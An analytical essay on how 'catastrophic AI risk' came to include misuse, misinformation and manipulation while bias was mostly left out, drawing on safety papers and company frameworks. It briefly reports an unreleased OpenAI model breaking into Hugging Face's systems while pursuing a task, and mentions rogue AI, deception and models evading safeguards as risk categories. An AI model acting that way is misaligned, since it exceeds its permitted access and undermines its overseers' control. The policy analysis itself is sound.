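Three questions distinguish most of these concepts: whether the claim keeps the category's name, whether the category's boundaries move, and whether the old explanation of how the harm comes about also applies to the new case.

| | Name | Boundaries | Causal story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categorisation | Stays | Stay put | Carries over |
| Domain expansion | Stays | Move outward | Carries over wholly, partly or not at all |
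| Domain contraction | Stays | Move inward | Still fits the cases that remain |
| Frame extension | The new problem has its own | Stay put | Carries over |
| Frame dispute | Stays | Usually stay put | Has a rival |

Whether a claim counts as an expansion does not depend on the cause it gives for the problem, though that cause affects which remedies make sense. Jenness and Broad (1994), in *Antiviolence Activism and the (In)visibility of Gender*, found that the gay and lesbian projects used strategies and frames much like those of the women's movement, including the idea of sexual terrorism, but left out patriarchy, which was central to the feminist explanation. Someone could therefore accept the wider category of violence without accepting the feminist account of its cause.

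To apply the questions to AI, suppose that a government adopts a policy on "catastrophic AI risk", which it defines as an AI system escaping human control and killing a very large number of people. A model later helps a malicious laboratory technician make a contagious pathogen, and an adviser calls this a catastrophic AI risk. The adviser has kept the name but widened the definition to include a model that did what a person asked of it. The causal story only partly carries over. The pathogen could kill just as many people, but restricting who can use the model would help against a malicious technician and do little about a model with dangerous goals of its own. The adviser's claim is a horizontal domain expansion, since the new case is different in kind but not necessarily milder.

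Next, somebody circulates a faked video of a candidate taking a bribe, two days before an election. If the adviser classes this as catastrophic AI risk too, the boundaries move outward and downward, since a stolen election is terrible but needn't kill anyone. The causal story no longer holds unless the adviser adds a link, perhaps that voters who can't trust any recording will be unable to control dangerous technology. The electoral commission may instead use categorisation, treating the video as a false statement about a candidate, which the law already forbids. A campaigner who calls it "information pollution" and wants the platforms to pay for the clean-up has extended a frame from environmental policy. The three questions classify what people say about an event, so the same video can fall under three different headings.

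The last case is a hiring tool that marks down applications from women. Calling this employment discrimination is plain categorisation in countries where the law forbids the outcome whether a manager or a program produces it. Calling it a catastrophic AI risk, on the government's definition, would be an enormous expansion. People have never agreed on what "AI safety" covers, so we can't say whether calling the tool a safety problem expands the category or applies it to a case that always belonged.

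A category's name also sometimes changes as the category grows. Giovannoni's *Social policy considerations in defining psychological maltreatment* describes "child maltreatment" as a fairly new umbrella term for abuse, neglect, sexual abuse and their subcategories. A strict reading of the first question would miss this expansion, so it is better to ask whether people treat the new name as a replacement for the old one.

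People can also be wrong about where the old boundaries were. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies that had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American diagnostic manual, from the third (1980) to the fifth (2013). It found no general loosening of the criteria, although many critics of psychiatry believed they had steadily loosened. The criteria for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had widened. An analyst could apply the same method to AI policies by checking a fixed list of cases against the dated text of the old policy and the new.

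### Whether widening is a sign of exaggeration

A widening domain does not by itself mean that a concern is probably exaggerated, though the argument for that conclusion is appealing. Adding cases to an accepted category takes little evidence, and advocates gain from it because a bigger problem attracts more money and allies. On this argument, they will add cases whether or not those cases are serious, so their interests explain the domain's continued growth better than the discovery of new harms does.

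The first two premises are plausible, and Best and Kitsik both give reasons to believe them. But if advocates widen a domain regardless of how serious the danger is, they will widen the domains of real dangers too. Widening is therefore evidence of exaggeration only to the extent that exaggerated concerns widen more often than sound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic initially gives a concern a 50% chance of being exaggerated, and that 80% of exaggerated concerns widen, compared with 60% of sound ones. Learning that this concern has widened should raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 57%. If 80% of both kinds widen, the estimate shouldn't change. Widening looks suspicious because it is assumed to be easy, but the easier it is, the closer the two rates are likely to be and the weaker the evidence.

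Nobody knows how often social problems widen in this way. Best says that most constructionist research consists of case studies, and scholars choose cases because they are interesting, so the published cases aren't a fair sample of problems that widened, let alone of problems that didn't. A category may also widen because its worst cases are becoming rarer, rather than because widening it serves advocates' interests or because new harms have been discovered. David Levari and colleagues showed a similar effect in 2018, when people asked to pick out blue dots began to call purple dots blue as the blue ones became rarer.

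Widening the problem of tobacco from smokers to the people around them proved well founded. The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Minnesota restricted smoking in public places in 1975, when there was little evidence that other people's smoke caused serious disease. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of more than 91,000 non-smoking wives, in which the wives of heavy smokers died of lung cancer about twice as often as the wives of non-smokers. The tobacco industry attacked the study, but by 1986 the Surgeon General had concluded that breathing others' smoke causes lung cancer.

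Someone who dismissed the danger of secondhand smoke in 1975 because campaigners were expanding their cause would have been wrong, though they could fairly have asked for better evidence. Secondhand smoke is also much less harmful than smoking. Later estimates put the increase in a bystander's risk of lung cancer at 20 to 30%, while smokers are at least fifteen times as likely to get the disease as people who have never smoked.

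The American campaign over missing children went less well. By the mid-1980s, photographs of missing children appeared on milk cartons and grocery bags (Best, 1994, *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*). The category included runaways and children taken by a parent in a custody dispute, but organisations such as Child Find gained by linking their cause to sympathy for parents whose children had been abducted by strangers. Campaigners often said that 1.5 million children went missing every year and that strangers took 50,000 of them. A commentary in Education Week (1985) complained of "an inflation of statistics that verges on paranoia". The first national study, which covered 1988, estimated 200 to 300 kidnappings a year of the kind that parents feared, in which a stranger takes a child far away, holds the child for ransom, or means to keep or kill the child. The campaigners' figure for strangers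 was more than 150 times too high, unless it included much less serious incidents.

Child abuse is a cleaner example of domain expansion than missing children, which was a new term with a wide domain almost from the start. In the 1980s some therapists, police officers and prosecutors came to believe that organised satanic cults were abusing large numbers of children. A federally funded survey, reported in 1994, collected more than 12,000 accusations of ritual abuse and found clear corroborating evidence of an organised cult in none of them. Child sexual abuse in general also gained attention in the 1980s, and abuse by relatives and family friends was real and common. A person who knew only that the domain of child abuse was widening in 1985 could not have told which of these two additions would be supported by evidence.

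Counting cases doesn't settle the matter either. The National Academies' *Understanding Child Abuse and Neglect* (1993) notes that prominent groups called the rise in reports an "epidemic", although in 1986 the alleged maltreatment was unfounded for 47% of the children reported to child protection agencies. That percentage doesn't accurately measure false alarms, because social and economic factors affect which reports investigators can confirm. *The Hate Crime Agenda*, the opening chapter of Jenness and Grattet's book, leaves open whether hate-motivated conduct had increased when the new category drew attention to it.

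Expansion is therefore poor evidence for or against a campaign's original claim. If second-hand smoke had turned out to be harmless, cigarettes would still have killed smokers. An added case needs its own evidence, because it shares only a name with the original. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still believe that a language model might help to make a pathogen, and testing the model for that ability would provide no evidence about superintelligence.

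Adding dangers to "catastrophic AI risk" also changes what a claim about it means. Each addition makes it more likely that at least one of the dangers will happen, but less likely that all of them are as bad as the first. The claim becomes misleading when advocates combine the probability that any of the dangers will happen with the severity of the worst one. Missing-children campaigners did something similar when they presented a total made up mostly of runaways and family disputes alongside the story of a murdered child.

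Expansion counts against the original claim when it conceals a failed prediction. Suppose advocates predict a certain disaster by a certain date, it doesn't happen, and they then add milder events to the category and cite those as proof that they were right. The milder events may be real and may deserve attention, but the prediction still failed. Anyone judging the advocates' record should use the definition they had when they made the prediction.

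## How misuse and misinformation came to count as catastrophic risks

In the early literature on existential risk, the danger from AI was the machine itself. Bostrom's 2002 article on ways that humanity could end listed a badly programmed superintelligence separately from engineered diseases and the misuse of nanotechnology. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, kept this division. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI dealt mainly with makers who fail to give a powerful system the goals they intended, while other contributors wrote about biotechnology and nuclear terrorism.

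Fifteen years later, a leading text from the same tradition counted AI-assisted bioterrorism, and even propaganda, among the catastrophic risks of AI. The change is fairly easy to date because most of the texts in between state their scope near the beginning.

### What each text set out to cover

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, connected the worry about uncontrolled AI with ordinary machine learning. It deals with accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when, for example, designers specify the wrong objective. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to. In Haslam's terms this was vertical creep, since "AI safety" now covered harms as minor as a broken vase as well as extinction. Amodei and colleagues still limited the category to accidents. They said they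 strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they left that work to others.

Two years later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) devoted a report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, to deliberate harm. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which somebody uses or subverts AI with "an aim to undermine the security of another individual, organisation or collective". They sorted the threats into digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security, which covered surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. They left out mass unemployment and races between developers who skimp on safety, although they called such threats real and urgent.

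Eleven of the report's 26 authors gave an affiliation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so people who studied extinction had a large part in it. Yet the report treated misuse as a new problem alongside AI safety, rather than expanding AI safety to include it. It described AI safety as an adjacent field concerned with unintended harm, and it put the arrival of human-level AI outside its main scope.

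In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) counted only one outcome, human extinction. They chose it over global catastrophe in general for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability", because nearly everyone agrees that the species should survive. They also stated that present-day AI posed no existential risk. But they were less strict about causes. Their central danger was "prepotent" AI, technology that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. It need not be as intelligent as a person, and someone might release it on purpose. They added a second tier of social conditions that make disaster more likely, including development races, economic displacement, growing dependence on machines, and damage to public discussion of the risk.

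The meaning of "safety" was widening too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the 2016 list of accidents with a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and others, which added monitoring and "systemic safety", which covers dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks that AI makes worse. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) listed eight speculative hazards that could contribute to existential risk, defined as a risk that could "permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential". Badly specified goals, unexpected abilities, deception and power-seeking are all ways for makers to lose control of a system. The other four hazards could arise even when a machine does exactly what somebody wants: weaponisation, enfeeblement (people forget how to run things for themselves), "eroded epistemics" (misinformation or manipulative machines make people less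 rational) and value lock-in (one group's values become permanent).

A year later Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also lowered the bar for severity. Their subject was events with "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people", and existential risks were the subset from which humanity could never recover. They sorted the risks by cause into four groups:

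- malicious use, in which people intend the harm
- the AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems
- organisational risks, which are accidents of the kind that destroyed the reactor at Chernobyl
- rogue AIs, which escape their makers' control

The danger that had been almost the whole subject for Bostrom and Yudkowsky now fell mostly in the last group. The first group included engineered disease, which Bostrom had listed separately, so this was domain expansion. The four groups share what can be called the catastrophe frame, in which AI's central danger is sudden, very large or irreversible harm to humanity, whoever or whatever causes it.

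Later authors take the wider domain for granted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment (a system knowingly acting against its developer's intent) and accidents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a group in control of a perfectly obedient AGI could use it to dominate the world. Aligning AI with its makers' wishes had been nearly the entire remedy for people who feared only that it would escape human control, but alignment leaves the danger of misuse in place and may well increase it, because an obedient system is more useful as a weapon.

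### Three routes into the category

Existential-risk advocates have connected present harms to catastrophe by arguing that these harms could grow to a catastrophic scale, that they are precursors to catastrophe, and that addressing them is practice for preventing it. Each argument needs different evidence and leaves out some aspect of the present harms.

The scaling-up argument is that AI will enlarge harms that already happen. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to remove the trade-off between how many attacks a criminal can make and how well each one works. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster studies one victim and writes a message tailored to them. This takes time, but a machine could do it for thousands of victims at once. Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to disease. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and access to create new pathogens, and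 say that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. By that reasoning, the chance would be a hundred times higher if AI assistants raised the number to 3 million.

Bioterrorism differs from fraud in more than scale. A fraudster can get money with an email, whereas a bioterrorist has to want mass death, obtain materials and succeed at delicate laboratory work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek toxic molecules, and it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. This is alarming, but designing a molecule is far easier than making and spreading it. Their assumption of proportionality also treats each newcomer as equally dangerous as each existing expert. Newcomers might be more dangerous, because no university or employer has vetted them, or less dangerous, because they have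 instructions but no laboratory experience.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* opens its section on malicious use with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The case gives some support to the worry that AI could give malicious groups expertise they lack. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin had failed. Expert advice from an AI system might have made a difference, though the cult would still have had to do the laboratory work.

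Treating misuse as catastrophic only at a large scale leaves out the victims of the original, smaller harms. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice has not suffered a catastrophe in this sense, and neither have a thousand such pensioners. They need banks to refund them and telephone companies to block the callers, whereas the usual remedy for bioterrorism is to restrict who can use the most capable models.

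The precursor route needs no single enormous event. Its claim is that a present harm weakens a society's defences against some later catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a formula that shows the idea:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

Misinformation raises vulnerability and lowers the ability to cope here, but it adds no new hazard. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people who never know whom to trust retreat into groups that share their beliefs and stop cooperating with everyone else. They also object, somewhat oddly, that misinformation would make it harder for humanity to discuss existential risk from AI. Critch and Krueger had the same worry and listed damage to that discussion as a hazard.

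The formula can't produce a number because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge, its multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. They also reject the demand that every researcher show a direct link to disaster, because it would exclude remote and indirect causes. That objection is reasonable, since investigators of air crashes look at maintenance budgets and management culture. But without some such demand, the argument has no obvious limit. Corruption, bad schools and the closure of local newspapers also make a society worse at responding to danger. Anyone using this argument for AI misinformation should estimate how much it weakens that response, compared with the misinformation that people already produce unaided.

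When misinformation counts as a catastrophic risk because it erodes general trust, individual lies and their victims mostly drop out of the analysis. A faked nude photograph of a schoolgirl counts only to the extent that it adds to general distrust. Commercial causes can drop out too. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that a man's suicide was partly attributed to his conversations with a chatbot, but they use the case to show that AIs can win people's trust, which powerful actors could then exploit for disinformation. They don't discuss there why a company would want its chatbot to be so engaging. They discuss corporate power elsewhere and warn that companies may use AI to manipulate customers into spending more, so the omission comes from the argument they are making rather than from indifference to business.

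Practice is the most modest of the links. Researchers can use a present failure to develop methods for more dangerous systems. Critch and Krueger give the example of self-driving cars, which can kill people but can't end humanity. They say a solution would be valuable if it also worked on much more powerful systems, but could create a false sense of security if it didn't. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly recommend building in safety early, because many early internet protocols lacked security features and the internet is still less secure as a result. None of them claims that a car is an existential risk, so this isn't really domain expansion, though it does give someone who cares only about extinction a reason to fund work on cars.

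The setting in which the harm occurred gets left out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, matches three of the 2016 problems to real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks handle badly. Amodei and colleagues had classified accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong. Such a classification has no obvious place for a manager who buys an unsuitable system, or for people who have no way to refuse it.

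Misinformation came to count as a catastrophic risk mainly as a precursor to catastrophe, which is the hardest of the three links to test, and its status has been insecure ever since. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that misinformation is on some lists of large-scale risks, but that people often treat research on it, like research on bias and privacy, as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

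### Persuasion and manipulation in company frameworks

Since 2023, AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. Companies assign staff to these risks and can delay a product because of them, so including a risk matters more here than in a survey paper. Two of the largest developers have moved in opposite directions on the danger of AI that changes people's minds.

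| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Tracks persuasion as one of four categories | Has no framework yet |
| May 2024 | No change | Publishes its first framework, without manipulation |
| April 2025 | Drops persuasion | No change |
| September 2025 | No change | Adds harmful manipulation |
| April 2026 | No change | Keeps harmful manipulation in version 3.1 |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and rated each on a four-step scale. A model at the medium level of persuasion could produce text roughly as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, which would help ordinary scammers. One at the critical level could get almost anyone to act against their own interest, and OpenAI called this "a powerful weapon for controlling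 nation-states". This is a clear case of scaling up, because the same category runs from scams to the control of governments. OpenAI also tied deployment to the ratings, promising to deploy only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

In a statement for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated, and said that a revision was coming. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, removed it. To qualify for tracking, a risk now had to meet five criteria:

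1. Plausible: someone can identify a path from the model's ability to the harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow the ability closely.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could have done it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

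OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones they failed. The last two seem most likely, because propaganda is old and usually works slowly enough for opponents to answer it. Severity is a less convincing reason, because a model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything could surely cause harm on the required scale.

OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Most of these measures govern how people use a model that is already on sale, whereas a tracked category can keep a model from going on sale.

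Parts of the old persuasion category survived under other names. In 2023 OpenAI had included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) in it. In 2025 it moved deception into a new research category on models that undermine their safeguards, and social engineering into one on models that act for long periods without human direction. The framework therefore kept the risks closest to the old fear of escape, such as models manipulating people to evade supervision or carry out an attack, but no longer covered models that change the public's mind, the risk closest to misinformation.

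Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, and Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o and o1 medium on persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked their release. This gave the company a possible motive for dropping the category, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI acted on that motive.

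Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework originally covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but not manipulation, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is a threshold at which a model could, without added safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

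The company presented the change as part of an evidence-based effort to stay ahead of emerging risks. It also had a more practical reason, because two months earlier the European Union's Code of Practice had named harmful manipulation as a risk for developers to assess. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" and described a method for testing manipulation on human participants. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour afterwards.

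Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists manipulation beside CBRN and cyberattacks as a kind of misuse, but treats it a little less thoroughly than some of the others. The April update added a lower tier of thresholds, meant to catch significant risks earlier, for CBRN and for machine-learning research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. The framework's definition of misuse covers "threat actors" who use a model's abilities to cause harm. That doesn't seem to include a company whose own chatbot keeps lonely customers talking because talking is profitable. The definition therefore omits the commercial causes that AI ethics scholars stress.

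OpenAI and Google DeepMind could read much the same research, but they made opposite decisions about persuasion a little over five months apart. Their rules for inclusion explain much of the difference. OpenAI asked whether the harm was new and either sudden or irreparable, while Google DeepMind asked whether misuse could reasonably lead to large-scale harm, a test that persuasion meets much more easily.

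OpenAI's list may change again. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds set mostly in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September it was still applying the existing thresholds.

### A wider audience or more capable models

One explanation for the wider definition of catastrophic risk is that existential-risk advocates wanted more people to listen. Ministers who find superintelligence far-fetched already understand the threat of terrorism, and national security officials have budgets. There is some direct evidence for this explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues say in a footnote that they wrote their overview for "a wide audience", unlike most of their work, and Brundage and colleagues recommended bringing more kinds of experts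 into the discussion.

However, the footnote explains only the paper's stories, pictures and simple style, not its list of risks. Weaponisation and misinformation were already in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for researchers a year earlier. Seeking broad agreement can also lead writers to focus on fewer risks, as it did when Critch and Krueger chose extinction because people would agree about it.

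Familiarity probably explains part of the choice. Engineered pandemics had been on Bostrom's list of existential risks since 2002, and effective altruists were already funding work to prevent them. AI-assisted bioterrorism combined two dangers that the same people already feared, so they needed little persuading. This would also help explain why bioterrorism became a central example of misuse, while stalking, which AI can also assist, did not.

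The rival explanation, that models became able to do the things on the list, can't account for the first listings, which came too early. Brundage and colleagues published their report in February 2018, a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2. As late as April 2025, OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Until then severe misuse was largely a forecast, though Brundage and colleagues based theirs partly on evidence of how quickly AI-generated faces had become realistic between 2014 and 2017.

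The forecast has held up well in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, less than 17 months after that reassuring judgment, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model, Astra, had reached the critical threshold. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and an impressive result could attract customers. But it had already paused some of its work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, and the expense of that pause makes it less likely that the claim was only advertising.

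The same summer, another OpenAI model, still unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the model was trying to complete a task and "went rogue". Cyberattacks had entered the lists mainly as something malicious people would do with AI, but in this case the model had chosen the target. Someone who accepted cyberattack as a risk only because of criminals now has a reason to take loss of control more seriously. The breach fell far short of a catastrophe by OpenAI's definition, so it is more direct evidence of what models can do than of how much harm will follow.

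The evidence on biology is more mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such help. In early 2026 the research organisation Active Site published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with the models completed the core steps, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model users did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so later ones might help more, but it suggests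 that written advice is a poor substitute for laboratory practice.

The capability explanation fits persuasion worst. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* that short conversations with language models changed political opinions in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The effect on opinions has been harder to find outside the laboratory. Meta said that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during several major elections in 2024. But Meta was judging its own platforms, and fact-checkers would miss most private conversations with a chatbot.

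OpenAI removed persuasion from its list even though evidence of models' ability to persuade was growing and many people who doubt that AI could end the world worry about fake videos at election time. The companies' decisions seem to depend less on what models can do or how many people worry about a harm than on whether the harm looks like a weapon, with an identifiable attacker, a sudden effect and a body count. Bioterrorism has all three features, while misinformation usually has none of them, even when a great deal of it does serious damage.

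## Why bias and discrimination were left off most lists of severe risks

By 2023, when governments and companies began to list the severe risks of AI, researchers had already measured discrimination in face-analysis software, search engines and hospital algorithms, while nobody had yet seen a pathogen that AI had helped to make. The catastrophe frame no longer required extinction, and a biased model that thousands of employers use to sort applicants could arguably meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. Most of the lists nevertheless leave discrimination out or put it in a category that carries fewer duties.

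### Where public lists put discrimination

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley Park summit, defines AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including psychological and economic harm to individuals and groups. Discrimination fits that definition, but the organisers chose to focus on misuse and loss of control. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's own policies.

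The *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 Programme* listed bias, along with election disruption, crime and inequality, as a subject for a roundtable on frontier AI in society. The UK government's published summaries of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), omitted the word from the description of that roundtable. The participants discussed threats to civil rights, fairness and equality, but the summary of their discussion mentions bias only as a problem that AI might help to solve.

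*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists fairness, privacy and "bias mitigation" in a paragraph about AI in general, where the signatories call all these issues critically important. Misuse, loss of control and disinformation appear in the next paragraph, which is about frontier AI, and the declaration's closing agenda covers only frontier risks. A UK government press release described bias and privacy as risks "beyond frontier AI", which is odd, since the most capable models can be biased too. The organisers had at first left both misinformation and bias to others, but only misinformation ended up among the frontier risks.

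In the European Union, discrimination was on the main list at first but was later removed. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, and their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, according to *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

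The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept discrimination as one of five risks that every signatory would have to examine. The draft covered only large-scale illegal discrimination that came from a model's own tendencies rather than from deliberate misuse. One of its examples was a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to the many products other companies build with it.

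| Document | Weapons and cyberattacks | Misinformation or manipulation | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summit introduction, October 2023 | Main focus | Left to other processes | Left to other processes |
| Summit programme, November 2023 | Separate roundtable | Part of the roundtable on society | Part of the roundtable on society |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Frontier risk | Frontier risk | General AI risk |
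| EU Code, first draft, November 2024 | Systemic risk | Systemic risk | Systemic risk if large-scale |
| EU Code, second draft, winter 2024–25 | Systemic risk | Systemic risk if large-scale | Systemic risk if large-scale and illegal |
| EU Code, final text, July 2025 | Developers must always assess it | Developers must always assess it | An example to consider |

The change came with the third draft, which the Commission unveiled on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had limited the compulsory assessment to risks that strictly emerge from "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Another group,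 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), complained that assessing discrimination, privacy violations and other risks to fundamental rights had become optional.

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Non-discrimination appears only in a long list of examples that developers draw on when they look for further risks. The chapter also lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of risk, and its definition of harmful manipulation mentions exploiting people's protected characteristics. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess the four specified risks and are expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer could therefore still identify discrimination as a systemic risk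 of its model, although the Code no longer specifies it as one.

Absence from the drafting doesn't fully explain this outcome. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the Bletchley roundtable on society, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code. But her group dealt with governance, and another dealt with risk assessment.

The International AI Safety Report, which surveys evidence to inform governments, has a broader scope. In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) quotes the 2025 edition as reporting new evidence of "more subtle forms of bias" in general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Neither edition is binding, so including another risk in the report places no obligation on developers.

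### Company frameworks and their two exceptions

Silva and her co-author, Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, examined company policies and then research papers. They report that frontier safety frameworks have converged on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most have no threshold that would require a company to act if its model worked worse for one racial group, repeated stereotypes on a large scale, or disadvantaged Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice.

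NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes, perhaps partly because Cohere sells mainly to other businesses, which could be sued over a discriminatory product. These two examples show that a developer can include discrimination in a frontier framework, though they are too few to establish a pattern.

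OpenAI and Anthropic leave bias out of their thresholds, but the reports they publish with new models have often included scores on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. If a model fails a test for bioweapons, the framework requires the company to add safeguards or delay the release, but a poor BBQ score usually has no such consequence.

### What safety researchers write about

Silva and Oduro suspected that research would have the same gap. They took their theory from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented humanity as a whole. If that idea shapes AI safety, they reasoned, harm that could reach him will count as catastrophe and harm to Black people will count as bias. They set out three expectations, and said in advance what would contradict each:

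- Research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety research was growing.
- Safety researchers would mostly measure models, while studies of harm to Black people would draw on participants, audits and systems in use.
- Researchers would describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem, even when safety techniques caused it.

They tested these expectations on 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers from conferences between 2020 and 2025. To find them, a language model first sorted all the conference papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. Because this sorting was deliberately inclusive, a second model reread the 8,374 papers classed as safety or ethics and dropped any for which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

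Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers the conferences accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, and safety narrowly overtook ethics in 2025. Growth sped up between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers rose from 160 to 580. Nearly all of them (97.1%) appeared at mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing.

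Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. Among safety papers, the share ranged from 2% for those on interpretability to 46% for those on auditing. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Around 1% of safety papers included a study of human participants and 0.4% included an audit, compared with 10.5% and 4.9% of ethics papers.

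Only eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned race, and six of those mentioned it just as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one was about interpreting image generators and the other used Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss controlling AGI. No safety abstract named Black or African-diaspora communities. Ethics researchers named them in only 77 papers, or 1.8%, but at that rate about 40 safety papers would have done so.

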